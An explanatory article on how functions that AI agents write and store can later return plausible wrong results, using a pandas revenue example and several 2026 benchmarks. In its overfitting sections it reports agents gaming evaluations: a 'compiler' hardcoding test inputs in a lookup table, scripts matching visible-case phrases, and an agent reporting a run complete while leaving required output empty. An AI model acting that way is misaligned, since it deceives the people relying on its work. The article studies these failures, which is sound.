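# Silent wrong results from functions that AI agents write, store and reuse

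## How agents write, store and reuse functions

Some AI agents write small programs while they work, keep the ones that worked, and run them again in later tasks so they don't have to work out the same steps twice. But a program that gave the right answer once can later give a believable wrong answer, with no error message, when the data, the question or the machine has changed.

A language-model agent is software that uses a large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, to carry out a task in many steps. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent works as a loop. The model receives an observation, such as a user's request or the output of the last command, reasons about it and picks an action. The outcome of that action becomes the next observation. The important actions for stored programs are writing code and running it. Coding agents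 do both through a file editor and a shell, a program that accepts typed commands.

A function is a named piece of code that takes some input, carries out a fixed series of steps and returns a result. Other code runs the function, or "calls" it, by giving its name and the input. Suppose that an agent at a small company has to find out how much the company sold in March, and writes this function in the programming language Python:

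```python
def monthly_revenue(month):
    try:
        df = pd.read_csv("/workspace/data/sales.csv")
        df["date"] = pd.to_datetime(df["date"])
        rows = df[df["date"].dt.month == month]
        return rows["amount"].sum()
    except Exception:
        return 0.0
```

The function takes the number of a month, reads a table of sales from a fixed location on the disk, and converts the text in the date column to dates. It then keeps the rows whose month matches the input and returns the sum of their "amount" column. (`pd` stands for pandas, a Python library for working with tables.) If any line under `try` fails, Python skips the rest and runs the line under `except`, which returns 0.0. On the function's first task, the file holds sales from 2025, with dates in the US format, month first. The call `monthly_revenue(3)` returns 120,000, the correct total for March, but the function has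 several hidden faults.

### The life of a stored function

The agent could discard `monthly_revenue` once it has its answer. Coding agents that answer questions about large collections of files typically discard every script after each question and write new code for the next, according to *Unsupervised Tool Evolution for Coding Agents in Data-Lake Analytics* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). If the agent keeps the code for later tasks, the code becomes a stored function. The collection of stored functions an agent can choose from is its library.

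A function usually has to pass a check, called the admission test, before it enters the library. The test may check only that the code ran without an error, or it may compare the result with a known answer. A model then writes a short description of the function, such as "total revenue for a given month" for `monthly_revenue`.

In many systems a later search goes by that description. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Tools*, spell out the rule for a system that builds functions for scientific calculations. For an operation $O$ that the agent needs and a stored function $T$, the system computes

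$$\mathrm{sim}(O,T)=\cos\big(\mathrm{embed}(d_O),\,\mathrm{embed}(d_T)\big)$$

where $d_O$ and $d_T$ are the two descriptions and cos is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. If the best score in the library reaches a set threshold, the system reuses an existing function. If not, it writes a new one. The formula has no term for the code itself, for the file that the code reads, or for the conditions under which it once gave the right answer.

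A request for April's revenue would closely match the description of `monthly_revenue`. The agent handling the request (the calling agent) would then run the function with 4 instead of 3. The calling agent may not be the one that wrote the function, and it can call the function in a single line without reading the code. Newer functions can also call older ones. For example, a function for quarterly revenue could call `monthly_revenue` three times and add the results.

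*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge", divides the life cycle into seven stages. An agent discovers a recurring task, practises it, distils a general procedure, stores the procedure, retrieves it and combines it with others, executes it, and evaluates and updates it, which can mean retiring it. The survey rates Voyager, the best-known early system, as fully covering the first six stages but only partly covering evaluation and update.

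### The early tool-making systems

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, May 2023) describes an agent that plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft items from them. The agent acts by running JavaScript functions written by GPT-4. GPT-4 gets up to four rounds for each task. After each round, the system runs the code in the game and gives GPT-4 the game's messages, any error, and the verdict of a second copy of GPT-4, which looks at the player's state and judges whether the task has succeeded. If that verdict is success, a cheaper model writes a description of at most six sentences and the system stores the function in a library. For each new task, the system looks up the five functions whose descriptions match best and gives them to GPT-4 to build on.

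The prompt for writing descriptions includes a sample function, `mineCobblestone`, which checks the player's inventory for a wooden pickaxe, calls `craftWoodenPickaxe` if there is none, and then mines eight blocks of cobblestone. Wang and colleagues evidently foresaw problems with reuse. They tell GPT-4 that other functions will build on its code, so the code should be generic and should not make strong assumptions about the inventory, which may be different next time. But GPT-4 may not follow these instructions, and the check that follows covers only the current task, so a function that ignores them can still pass.

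*Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system designed to save money by having an expensive model write functions for a cheaper one to use. GPT-4 writes one Python function for each type of task, such as finding a meeting time that suits everyone. It works from three solved examples and tests the function on three more. If a test fails, GPT-4 rewrites the function call in the test, not the function itself. After too many failures, the system abandons the function. If the function passes, GPT-3.5 Turbo receives it with examples of how to turn a question into a function call, and handles all later questions of that type. A third model, the dispatcher, decides whether an incoming request fits a stored function. Cai and colleagues call this a functional cache because it stores a way of computing answers instead of the answers themselves.

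Also in May 2023, *CREATOR* (Qian, Han and colleagues) split the work on a problem into four stages. The model first writes a general, documented function, then decides how to apply it to the numbers in the question. The system runs the code, and the model corrects it if an error message comes back. Separating the general method from the particular case improved accuracy on mathematics problems and produced functions that could in principle be reused for other questions.

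Methods of this kind can leave a great deal of clutter behind, and Wang, Neubig and Fried (2024), in *TroVE*, set out to keep the library small. For each question their system asks the model for fifteen solutions: five that import functions from the library, five that create a new function, and five that use neither. It throws out the solutions that crash and takes the answer that the remaining ones give most often. Among the solutions with that answer it picks the one with the fewest operations, and any new function in it joins the library. Every 200 questions the system also deletes each function with fewer than

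$$\lambda=\tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10}(n)$$

uses, where $n$ is the number of questions so far. After 200 questions λ is about 1.15, so a function with a single use goes, while a function with two uses is safe until the count passes 10,000. On a set of 5,376 word problems about tables, TroVE ended up with 10 functions. Writing functions separately for each question had left 3,175. The system never consults a correct answer along the way: agreement between solutions decides what comes in, and frequency of use decides what stays.

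### Current practice

Agents in 2026 readily write reusable code when they have somewhere to store it. *CUAWright* (2026) describes a system that gives a computer-operating agent a local workspace for its files. On OSWorld 2, a test set of desktop tasks, the model GPT-5.6 Sol saved at least one code file in 84.8% of the tasks. It produced 776 files and ran 192 of them more than once. In one task, the agent had to find a user's medical records among the files on a desktop, and it wrote a program to combine all the images into a single picture that it could read at once. These counts cover only reuse within a task, which is weaker evidence of reuse than a library kept across tasks would be.

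In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) counted how many of the tools agents wrote were reused in later tasks. They gave agents a shell, a directory that persisted between tasks, and a prompt that encouraged them to write tools for later. Over 174 tasks in a simulated software company, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 21 tools and reused 12, while GPT-5.5 wrote 12 and reused 6. Over 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law, Opus wrote 32 and reused 14, while GPT-5.5 wrote 10 and reused all of them.

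TEAL, a more elaborate system designed by Yang and colleagues, works on data lakes, which are large stores of mixed tables, documents and raw files. One agent, the Worker, answers questions. The Explorer surveys the files and proposes tools for the Worker, while the Critic proposes tools after studying the Worker's past attempts for wasted steps and mistakes. A fourth agent writes the code and runs unit tests (small automatic checks on a single function). A fifth maintains a guide to when the Worker should use each tool. The Worker then answers the same questions again with the new tools. The system keeps a change if, in at least one of these reruns, the Worker used the tool and finished without taking many more steps. If the answer changed, an additional agent compares the two attempts and can reject the rerun when the evidence favours the old answer. No step relies on a correct answer from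 a human.

One of the resulting tools, `search_dataset_catalog`, takes a description of the data the Worker wants and returns the best-matching folders. It searches a 93-megabyte catalog of the lake. The system built this catalog once, in about four minutes, and the tool never rebuilds it during a task. The system revised the tool fourteen times, once so that it would return all the yearly editions of a table together. An agent can come to rely on a single stored function for nearly every answer it gives. In the final test, the Worker called this tool in all 80 new tasks, and a similar catalog tool in another TEAL library appeared in 97.1% of test runs.

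Lu and colleagues' system adds functions to its library as it works. It checks that a new function has valid syntax, runs, and makes sense for the scientific field. It then breaks the function into smaller units, rejects any that are too similar to existing ones, and removes rarely used functions when the library exceeds its limit, which was 500 in their experiments. They also used the method to build a public collection of 925 functions for physics, chemistry, mathematics and materials science. For that collection, they had known answers to check against and kept only functions that had helped to reach a correct one.

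### Stored code and written skills

The literature often calls stored functions "skills", and since 2025 that word has had a second common meaning. In Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, a skill is a folder that contains a file of written instructions, named SKILL.md, and can also contain scripts and reference documents. The agent loads the name and description of every skill when it starts, and reads a skill's full instructions only when that skill looks relevant. Anthropic made the format an open standard in December 2025. Zhou and colleagues accordingly sort skills by whether text, code, or both accompany the instructions.

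A model interprets written instructions afresh each time and may detect that a step does not suit the current case, whereas a script carries out the same steps every time. Anthropic gives the example of a skill for PDF files that includes a Python script for extracting form fields. The agent can run the script without loading either the script or the PDF into the text that the model reads. Anthropic presents the consistency of code as an advantage, which it is when the script is correct, but a script that contains a mistake will repeat it each time it runs.

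People can write skills by hand, and when Anthropic launched the format, it said it hoped agents would eventually write and evaluate their own. Skills already overlapped with stored functions, however. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, an article about connecting agents to outside systems through code, describes agents that save working code as functions for future use, and adds that a SKILL.md file turns such functions into a skill. A script in a skill folder is therefore a stored function if an agent wrote it during one task and kept it for others, but a page of instructions is not, even if an agent wrote it.

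### Silent and loud failure

A loud failure is a run that stops or returns an explicit error. In Voyager, for example, GPT-4 wrote code to craft an "acacia axe", which does not exist in Minecraft, and the run stopped with the message that there was no item of that name. GPT-4 received the message in its next prompt and changed the code to craft a wooden axe.

A silent failure is a run that returns a wrong result in the expected form with no sign of an error. For example, `monthly_revenue` would fail silently if it returned 95,000 for a month in which the company took 120,000, because the calling agent would still receive a number, as it expected. Yang and colleagues list several ways this happens with data tools. A tool can run without errors but read a table at the wrong level of detail, lose rows while parsing a file, or join two tables on columns that do not correspond. Such failures were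 common in the experiment in *Beyond Task Completion* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026), where 215 of 222 stored functions ran without errors but scored zero on inputs that their author had never seen.

The system built by Qian and colleagues tries to correct code only when running it produces an error message. If the code runs to the end, the system takes whatever the code printed as the answer.

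## Why passing one test is not enough to store a function

An agent that writes a function in the middle of a task usually has only one input to try it on, the one that came with the task. Let $x_0$ be that input, let $f$ be the function, and let $g(x)$ be the correct answer for an input $x$. The admission test then checks at most whether

$$f(x_0)=g(x_0).$$

Later calls use inputs that the test didn't cover, and the calling agent may send any input that fits the function's description. Let $X$ be the set of all such inputs. The function is safe to reuse only if, for every $x$ in $X$, it either returns the correct result, so that $f(x)=g(x)$, or stops with an error.

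For `monthly_revenue`, $x_0$ is the number 3 together with the sales file as it stood during the first task. The description, "total revenue for a given month", fits all twelve months and every later version of the file. The test showed only that one call returned 120,000, and the following function would have passed it too:

```python
def monthly_revenue(month):
    return 120000.0
```

The agent sees $x_0$ while writing the code and can revise the code until it gets $x_0$ right. A function that is right on only a small share $p$ of the inputs in $X$ can therefore pass almost as often as one with a high $p$. A pass would carry some information about $p$ if $x_0$ were a random draw from $X$, because the function would then pass with probability $p$. Fitting the code to $x_0$ is an example of what machine-learning researchers call overfitting, where a program matches the examples that shaped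 it and does worse on new ones. *SkillEvoReg* (2026) applies the idea to agents that update their own skills, and defines "skill-evolution overfitting" as the mismatch between the narrow evidence for an update and its lasting influence on later tasks.

Many systems, including Voyager and TroVE, cannot run even the one-input test because they have no correct answer to compare the output with. They can therefore store a function that was wrong on $x_0$ itself.

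### The EvolveTool-Bench experiment

The count of 215 failing functions out of 222 comes from EvolveTool-Bench, a benchmark that Kaliyev and Maryanskyy built to grade the functions that agents leave behind as well as the tasks they complete. An agent works through sessions of 11 related tasks, which have six roles:

| Role | Tasks per session | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 3 | Use functions that are in the library from the start |
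| Gap | 2 | Write new code, because no existing function fits |
| Variant | 2 | Solve a task where it can reuse earlier code or write it again |
| Compose | 1 | Combine several functions |
| Regress | 1 | Repeat something that worked earlier, after the library has grown |
| Adversarial | 2 | Handle edge cases |

The main results cover eight sessions. In five, the agent decodes or checks data in unusual file formats that models could not have learned in training. The other three involve numerical work such as curve fitting and signal processing. Seed tasks are not graded. Of the remaining 64 tasks, 51 have an exact check on the answer. The library is reset for each session, so the experiment covers reuse within a session but not over weeks of work.

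Kaliyev and Maryanskyy used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and ran every session three times. They compared three ways of creating functions. In the One-Shot protocol, the model writes a function in a single attempt. In the CREATOR-style protocol, based on the design of Qian and colleagues, the model decides what it needs before it writes the code. In the ToolMaker-style protocol, the model diagnoses faults and rewrites the function.

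The first runs did not save the code, so the researchers ran the sessions again and kept the final version of each function. They then ran held-out tests of the job each function was supposed to do, such as decoding one of the file formats. They used between 10 and 22 inputs per function, with a median of 11, including both ordinary inputs and awkward ones meant to expose weak code.

| Protocol | Stored functions | Functions with any held-out input right | Mean held-out correctness |
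|---|---|---|---|
| One-Shot | 119 | 0 | 0.000 |
| ToolMaker-style | 19 | 0 | 0.000 |
| CREATOR-style | 84 | 7 | 0.049 |
| All | 222 | 7 | 0.018 |

96.8% of the functions got every held-out input wrong. In the same sessions, the agents still completed 31% to 34% of the tasks that had an exact check, and One-Shot even had the highest completion rate in the first set of runs. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy attribute this to the inputs tested, since the check on a task covers only the one call that the task needed, while the held-out tests cover the whole job.

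The CREATOR-style function `decode_arise_binary_records` decodes a binary file format. The session that produced it passed half of its checked tasks. The agent reused the function once, correctly, so there was no sign of a fault during the session. The function then got all 12 held-out inputs wrong. It scored 0.78 out of 1 for code quality, which covers documentation, error handling and similar features.

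In the next session, the same model wrote `validate_records_against_schema`, which checks whether records have the required structure. The version it wrote in each of the three repetitions handled all 11 held-out inputs correctly.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy also classified reuse as correct or incorrect according to whether the task succeeded. In all three protocols, roughly two-thirds of reuse calls occurred in tasks that failed. An agent that created no functions and had only the original library showed a similar rate, so much of the failure may come from hard tasks and a weak model. The classification does not show how many tasks failed because of a flawed stored function.

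In a separate run with Claude Sonnet, a larger model, the agent wrote a decoder, `decode_abr_format`, and its own tests, but the function passed only half of them. The session ended with a score of 0.95, yet the function got all 12 held-out inputs wrong. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy attribute the high session score to the function, but they record only two reuse calls, one correct and one incorrect, so the agent probably solved most of the session's tasks without it. If so, the trace shows that a good session score is poor evidence about a function in the library, but it is weaker evidence of how often an overfitted function gives the right answer.

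### Other explanations for the zeros

The held-out tests could be passed, so impossible tests do not explain a result this extreme. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy wrote a correct function by hand for each of the 16 capabilities, and these functions passed every test. While doing this, they found and repaired two test entries that no function could have passed. The repairs did not change any agent-written function's score. The researchers had written the tests before any agent created a function, so the tests were not aimed at particular mistakes.

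The scoring was also strict in that it tested each function on every capability involved in the task during which the agent wrote it. A function meant for only one of several capabilities would lose marks unfairly. But it would still score above zero if it handled that one well, so this rule alone cannot explain the zeros.

A mismatch between the functions and the tests is harder to rule out. Each agent chose its own arguments and output format, and Kaliyev and Maryanskyy do not explain how they fitted the test inputs to those arguments or compared outputs in different formats. A decoder that returned the right records as a list would score zero on every input if the test expected a dictionary (a Python structure that stores values under names). An overfitted decoder would normally get some ordinary inputs right, so it is suspicious that none of the 138 One-Shot and ToolMaker-style functions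 got a single input right.

Two functions from the Sonnet runs that scored zero for correctness add to the suspicion. `hmac_sha256` computes a standard kind of message signature with modules that come with Python, and `compute_crc32` computes a standard checksum, a number that helps to detect damaged data. Each may have a bug that spoils every output. But if the tests expected the result of the whole task, such as a decoded file, even a correct checksum function would score zero.

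On the other hand, `validate_records_against_schema` got full marks under the same procedure in three separate runs, so the procedure could handle at least some formats that an agent had chosen. Mismatches could explain part of the 96.8%, but the published results don't show how much.

Some of the failures were also crashes, which are not silent. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy use "silent rot" to mean that a function runs cleanly but gets every held-out input wrong. Yet the average robustness score, which measures how often a function handles the awkward inputs without crashing, was only 0.525, so on average the functions crashed on nearly half of those inputs. Even `decode_arise_binary_records` ran cleanly on only half of its inputs. The 96.8% is the share of functions that never gave a right answer on the held-out inputs. Because some calls crashed, the share of calls that failed silently must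 be lower.

A bigger problem with using the number as evidence about admission tests is that Kaliyev and Maryanskyy do not report how many of the 222 functions solved the task the agent wrote them for. About two-thirds of the checked tasks failed, so many of the functions probably did not solve theirs. Those functions would have failed even a one-input test, provided the test had the correct answer.

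The protocols also lacked some of the checks in the systems they imitate. According to Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, the original CREATOR and ToolMaker rely on reference tests or an existing code repository, neither of which the benchmark supplies. They warn against using the results to judge the original systems. The experiment gives good reason to distrust functions that a small model stores with little checking, but it does not measure how often a function passes a proper test on one input and then fails on others.

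An earlier version of the paper comes closer to measuring that. It includes ARISE, a system by Kaliyev that runs each new function on tests generated for it, tries to break it with awkward inputs, and adds it to the library only if it passes. ARISE created 22 functions with Claude Sonnet 4 and 13 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Each function received a quality score $Q_f$, the average of four parts:

$$Q_f=\tfrac14\,(C+R+G+Q)$$

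Here $C$ is the share of hidden tests the function passes, $R$ is robustness, $G$ is the share of new inputs on which it produces valid output, and $Q$ is code quality. The average score was about 0.34 with Sonnet and 0.35 with Haiku, and correctness was the weakest of the four parts. So functions that had passed the system's own tests passed, on average, at most about a third of the hidden ones. The doubts about mismatched formats apply here too, but these functions had at least gone through an admission test.

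*Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) deals with the format problem by scoring each tool's interface separately from its output. The benchmark has 508 tools, in 86 groups, for jobs such as searching for accommodation. A model reads a description of what users need, designs the tools' names and arguments, and writes the code. When GPT-5.1 could run and revise its code for up to ten steps, its programs started 94% of the time and its interfaces scored 0.87 out of 1 for similarity to the originals. Its outputs scored only 0.42 on ordinary tests, and 0.25 on a set that added boundary cases and invalid inputs.

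The output score averages two similarities, one for the names of the output's fields and one for its full text, so an output with a wrong number in the right field can still get much of the score. A perfect output scores 1 and no output scores below 0, so an average of 0.42 means that at most about 42% of the outputs were exactly right. Xia and colleagues therefore found many wrong outputs even where the interfaces mostly matched, which supports the view that Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's result is more than a formatting error. Xia and colleagues' scores are also far above Haiku's 0.018, but the measures differ too much for a direct comparison.

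### Overfitting in larger programs

In bigger projects, agents often receive several examples and detailed feedback, but their programs still work much better on those examples than on new cases. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on building whole agents, which is harder than writing a function. In ten of the tasks, a coding agent starts from an empty folder and receives a written requirement with two example cases. It can submit up to ten times, and after each submission it gets scores and comments on those two cases. The evaluators then freeze the finished agent and run it on six held-out cases.

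Five models each attempted the same ten tasks, producing 50 builds. Eleven of these builds had final scores of at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases.

One of them was a 2,073-line script for answering questions about business databases, written as an agent by the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The script searched each request for phrases from the two visible cases, such as "recognized net sales", and ran database queries written for those cases. Its score on the visible cases rose from 38 to 99 during development and ended at 96. The six held-out cases asked other questions about other databases. On five of them, the script stopped after a hundredth of a second because it did not recognise the request, and on the sixth it stopped because a table was missing.

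These failures were easy to detect, as were most failures among the newly built agents. Of 270 held-out runs with a full record, 157 (58%) failed a basic validity check, nearly always because the program exited with an error or ran out of time. AgentSWE is therefore better evidence of overfitting than of silent failure.

Silent failures also occurred in tasks where coding agents added features to existing products. One product was OpenWiki, an agent that writes software documentation. The modified version passed every validity check, but on every held-out case it left four of the five required output categories empty and reported its run as complete.

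Part of the gap comes from the benchmark's design. Wang and colleagues deliberately used the held-out cases to test parts of the requirement that the visible cases leave out. The requirement states those parts, so a careful builder could have prepared for them.

A third group of tasks allows a fairer comparison because the visible and held-out cases come from the same pool. In these tasks, a coding agent tries to improve a working agent. The chosen versions gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the held-out ones. Some of that difference is luck, because the evaluators kept whichever version scored best on 10 to 50 visible cases, and a version can score best by chance. But Wang and colleagues also found changes tailored to the visible cases in 14 of the 25 runs. One model sorted tasks by keyword and gave each kind its own instructions. It gained 59.4 points on the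 visible cases and lost 15.1 on the held-out ones.

Giving the coding agent more examples did not reliably help. In a smaller experiment on two tasks, it received zero, two or four visible cases, with three builds for each condition. The average held-out scores were 0, 34.3 and 33.2 for translating scientific PDFs, and 4.2, 33.5 and 15.2 for turning documents into slides. The first two examples apparently helped the agent understand the job, but another two gave no further benefit. With so few builds, the drop for slides could be chance.

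Reading the code did not reveal which agents would work either. A model graded the source code of all 50 newly built agents without running it. Excluding the agents built by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which came last on both measures, those that scored zero on the held-out cases had an average code grade of 44.2, compared with 45.8 for the rest.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, studied more conventional programs, from a parser for a common data format to an operating-system kernel. The coding agent gets a specification and an average of 59 visible tests, each of which checks one feature. The held-out tests combine the same features. For a database, for instance, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test would need both in a single query. The specification requires these combinations, so a correct program should pass both sets.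 The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

$$\Delta=s_{\text{visible}}-s_{\text{held-out}}$$

All the models scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests varied widely. The gap between the two scores was smaller for stronger models, but even the strongest had one. Giving the agents more rounds to revise their programs did not reliably close the gap.

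The gap also grew with the size of the program. The worst gap was 21 percentage points among tasks that needed under 10,000 lines of code, and 100 among those that needed more than 25,000. Zhao and colleagues call the gap "reward hacking", which means getting a high score without doing the job that the score is meant to measure. The term clearly fits some cases, such as one agent's 2,900-line "compiler" that kept the test inputs in a lookup table, a larger version of the one-line `monthly_revenue`. But the gap, $\Delta$, also includes honest mistakes in connecting features.

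The smallest program in SpecBench is about 1,500 lines long, much longer than a typical stored function. A ten-line function has fewer parts that can fail to work together, so the size trend gives some reason to expect smaller gaps of this kind. But a short function can still contain a wrong assumption about its input, and its author usually has far fewer than 59 tests.

### Libraries written from a specification

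Agents do better when they know in advance what a library is for. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote 15 libraries for purposes such as reading typed commands. Each agent got a list of required capabilities, two or three sample problems and up to four hours. Three less capable agents then used the libraries to solve 242 programming problems.

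Agents' programs passed roughly 84% to 86% of the tests with agent-written libraries, 86.4% without any library, and a similar share with established libraries written by people. Code written by one agent for others did not noticeably lower correctness in this setting. But the agents that wrote these libraries designed them for many future problems from the start, whereas an agent that stores a function after a task has usually written it for that task alone.

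The experiment could also miss faulty library functions, though. Orlanski and colleagues chose problems that agents could solve without a library, and they found that the agents often wrote code for things the library already provided. A faulty library function would not affect the test score when the agent wrote its own version.

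## Fixed paths, fixed constants and unstated assumptions about input

An agent that writes a function during a task often copies facts about that task into the code. In `monthly_revenue`, only the month is a parameter, a value that the caller supplies. The path `/workspace/data/sales.csv` and the column names `date` and `amount` are literals, values typed directly into the code, so every later call uses them, even when a new task needs different ones.

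### Details of the first task that stay in the code

A literal and a parameter give the same result on the first task, so an admission test on that task passes either version. The difference appears only when something changes:

| Literal | Change that causes a loud failure | Change that causes a silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| File path | The file no longer exists | New sales go into another file, and the old one stays |
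| Column name | The column gets a new name | The column keeps its name but now holds amounts before tax |
| Account number | The account no longer exists | The next request is about another customer |
| Date range | None likely | The next request is about a later year |
| Exchange rate | None likely | The rate moves |
| Threshold for a "large" order | None likely | The company adopts a new threshold |

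Suppose the company starts a new file, `sales_2026.csv`, in January 2026. If someone deletes the old file, `pd.read_csv` raises an error, but the `except` line in `monthly_revenue` would turn it into a result of 0.0. If the old file is still there, a request for March 2026 revenue makes the function read the 2025 file and return 120,000 instead of the correct 150,000. The output is a single number with no year, so it doesn't show that the function read the wrong file.

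Making the path a parameter would help, but the calling agent would then have to find the right file, and it could pick an old one.

*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) sorts the changes that make stored skills outdated into eight kinds. Several of these, such as a new web address, a changed setting or a new schema (the column names and types in a data source), would directly affect literals.

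A fixed path can override an explicit instruction. In one *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) task, an agent had to create four workflow files under `ci/`. It had a skill whose template used a different location, and it wrote the files to `.github/workflows/ci/` and changed a reference inside them to match. Without the skill, the agent used the specified folder. A script with the template's path hardcoded would write to that location every time.

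Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *HexaShell*, found copied constants in robot code. In an earlier version of their system, one agent operated simulated robot arms, and an "optimizer" agent wrote or repaired tools after each failed attempt. After 769 rounds, the optimizer had produced 327 commands in about 78,000 lines of Python. An audit found that the tools for seven of the 42 tasks contained object sizes copied from the practice scenes. These sizes are right only for the original objects. The later version measures each object from camera images instead.

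Gao and colleagues then froze the tools and ran them again on the practice scenes, where the tools succeeded in only 152 of 420 attempts (36%). The copied sizes can't explain that low rate, because they were still correct in those scenes and would cause errors in new ones. In an official test on new scenes, the tools succeeded 46.9% of the time, but that average was weighted differently across tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how much the copied sizes hurt performance.

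### Indexes and caches that outlive their data

A function may also rely on data that an agent prepared in advance. An index or catalog is a saved summary of a set of files that lets a function find things without reading every file again. A cache stores earlier results. Both can become wrong when the files change, unless something rebuilds them.

The catalog behind TEAL's `search_dataset_catalog` tool records each file's column names, estimated row count and some sample values. Another TEAL library has a 6-gigabyte index of the values inside the tables. If someone adds the 2026 edition of a crime table after the agent has built the catalog, the catalog has no entry for it, and a search may return the 2025 edition as the best match. If someone deletes the 2025 edition instead, the catalog still lists its path, and the agent gets an error when it tries to open the file. Yang and colleagues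 tested their tools on files that did not change, so their results don't measure this risk.

A cache stores each result under a key and returns it for any later request with the same key. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a cache keyed only by the search text can return an obsolete result after the index has changed. The same could happen to `monthly_revenue` if an agent added a cache keyed by month to make it faster. The first call for month 3 would store 120,000. If an accountant then added a late sale of 5,000 to the file, the next call would still return 120,000. Adding the file's last-modified time to the key would prevent this.

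*ChurnBench* (2026), a benchmark built around a simulated company's software licences, counts a wrong answer as a freshness error only if the answer was true when the system retrieved the data. The cached 120,000 is an error of this kind.

Stored conclusions are especially likely to go out of date when a change affects them only indirectly. *MemDerive* (2026) tested memory systems, which save information for an agent to use later, on data that changed over time. The systems updated 82.4% of the affected answers when a new record stated the change explicitly, but only 41.1% when the new answer had to be inferred from other changes. A simpler method, which searched the original records for each question, updated 83.3% of answers after explicit changes and 63.1% after indirect ones. Only 18 of the 106 changes were explicit, so the figures for explicit changes are rough. Memory systems are not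 stored functions, but a catalog or a cached total is also derived from other data, and a change to that data rarely includes a note that the total is now wrong.

*Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026), a paper on skills written for particular code repositories, notes that when a skill becomes outdated silently, there may be no error log to guide a repair.

### Unstated preconditions

A precondition is something that must be true before a function runs for its result to be right. `monthly_revenue` has several, none of which appear in its description. The file must cover a single year, each row must represent one sale, every amount must be present, and all amounts must be in the same unit and currency.

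Whether a violated precondition causes a loud or a silent failure depends on whether the code can still compute something. Let $R$ be the set of inputs for which the function $f$ runs to the end and returns a value, where an input includes the file that the function reads. As before, $g(x)$ is the correct answer. The silent failures are the inputs in

$$S=\{x\in R : f(x)\neq g(x)\}.$$

An input that violates a precondition is outside $R$ if the code stops, and in $S$ if the code runs but returns a wrong result. $S$ can be very large for a function like `monthly_revenue`, because addition runs without error on almost any numbers. A check that raises an error when a precondition is false makes $S$ smaller, which is the idea behind explicit function contracts.

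Suppose now that the company keeps adding sales to the original file instead of starting a new one. By April 2026 the file holds 120,000 in sales for March 2025 and 150,000 for March 2026. An agent that needs the revenue for March 2026 can pass only the number 3. The function keeps every row whose month is 3, from both years, and returns

$$120{,}000+150{,}000=270{,}000.$$

The result is 80% too high. If the agent compares it with the 120,000 from a year earlier, revenue seems to have more than doubled, when it rose by 25%. The fault appears gradually. In April 2026, a call for March already combines revenue from two years, while a call for December still returns the correct total for December 2025.

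Other changes to the file can have similar effects:

- **One row per sale:** If a new version of the file adds a subtotal on the last day of each month, the function counts March 2025 twice and returns 240,000.
- **No missing values:** When pandas adds up a column, it skips blank cells by default. If sales worth 25,000 have no amount, the function returns 95,000 instead of 120,000.
- **Units:** If the company starts to sell in Japan and enters yen in the same column, a sale of 10,000 yen, worth less than 100 dollars, adds 10,000 to the total.
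- **Sorted order:** A function that reads an account's latest balance from the last row returns the oldest balance if a new file lists the newest entries first.

Using the wrong text encoding, the rule for turning stored bytes into characters, can cause an error or silently corrupt the text. By default pandas reads files as UTF-8, in which many sequences of bytes are invalid, so it usually stops with an error if a file uses the older Latin-1 encoding and contains accented letters. Latin-1 has a character for every possible byte, so a function fixed to Latin-1 can read any UTF-8 file without an error, but it turns "Café" into "CafÃ©". A later search for sales to a customer called "Café" finds nothing.

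*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) examined model-written code for 180 programming tasks with incomplete descriptions. The code contained an average of 3.8 unstated assumptions per task, and in 86% of the tasks at least one was about the input. Wu writes that breaking these input assumptions causes runtime errors, not wrong results, but that is true of only some operations. In Python, `max` raises an error when given an empty list, while `sum` returns 0.

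Assumptions about output can also cause trouble when another agent reuses the code. One of Wu's examples is a seven-line function that finds two numbers in a list that add up to a target. It returns their positions, although the request did not say whether to return the positions or the numbers themselves. An agent that expects the numbers would instead receive their positions, which are also integers.

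The classic case of code reused outside its input range is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996, which used navigation software from Ariane 4. The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number had stayed within that limit on Ariane 4, so the engineers had left the conversion unprotected, and the official inquiry found no explanation of this decision in the code. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster, and the number went over the limit. The conversion raised an error, both navigation units shut down, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. The software did at least report the error. If it had dropped the digits that did not fit, as some conversions do, it would have passed on a wrong number without any error.

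### Why the writing agent may miss a precondition

An agent can write down what its code assumes about the data only if it notices those assumptions, and models often miss problems in the data even when they analyse a table for the first time. *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on questions about altered tables. Some alterations made a question impossible to answer. A model earned one point for declining to answer such a question or asking for clarification, and half a point for recognising the problem but answering anyway. The best model, GPT-5.5, earned 24% of the available points.

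The models earned 16.5% of the points on average when Shi and colleagues had removed necessary data, but only 0.5% when two values for the same fact conflicted or two different columns had the same header. If an agent overlooks an ambiguous header while writing a function, it will pick one meaning, and every later call will use that meaning.

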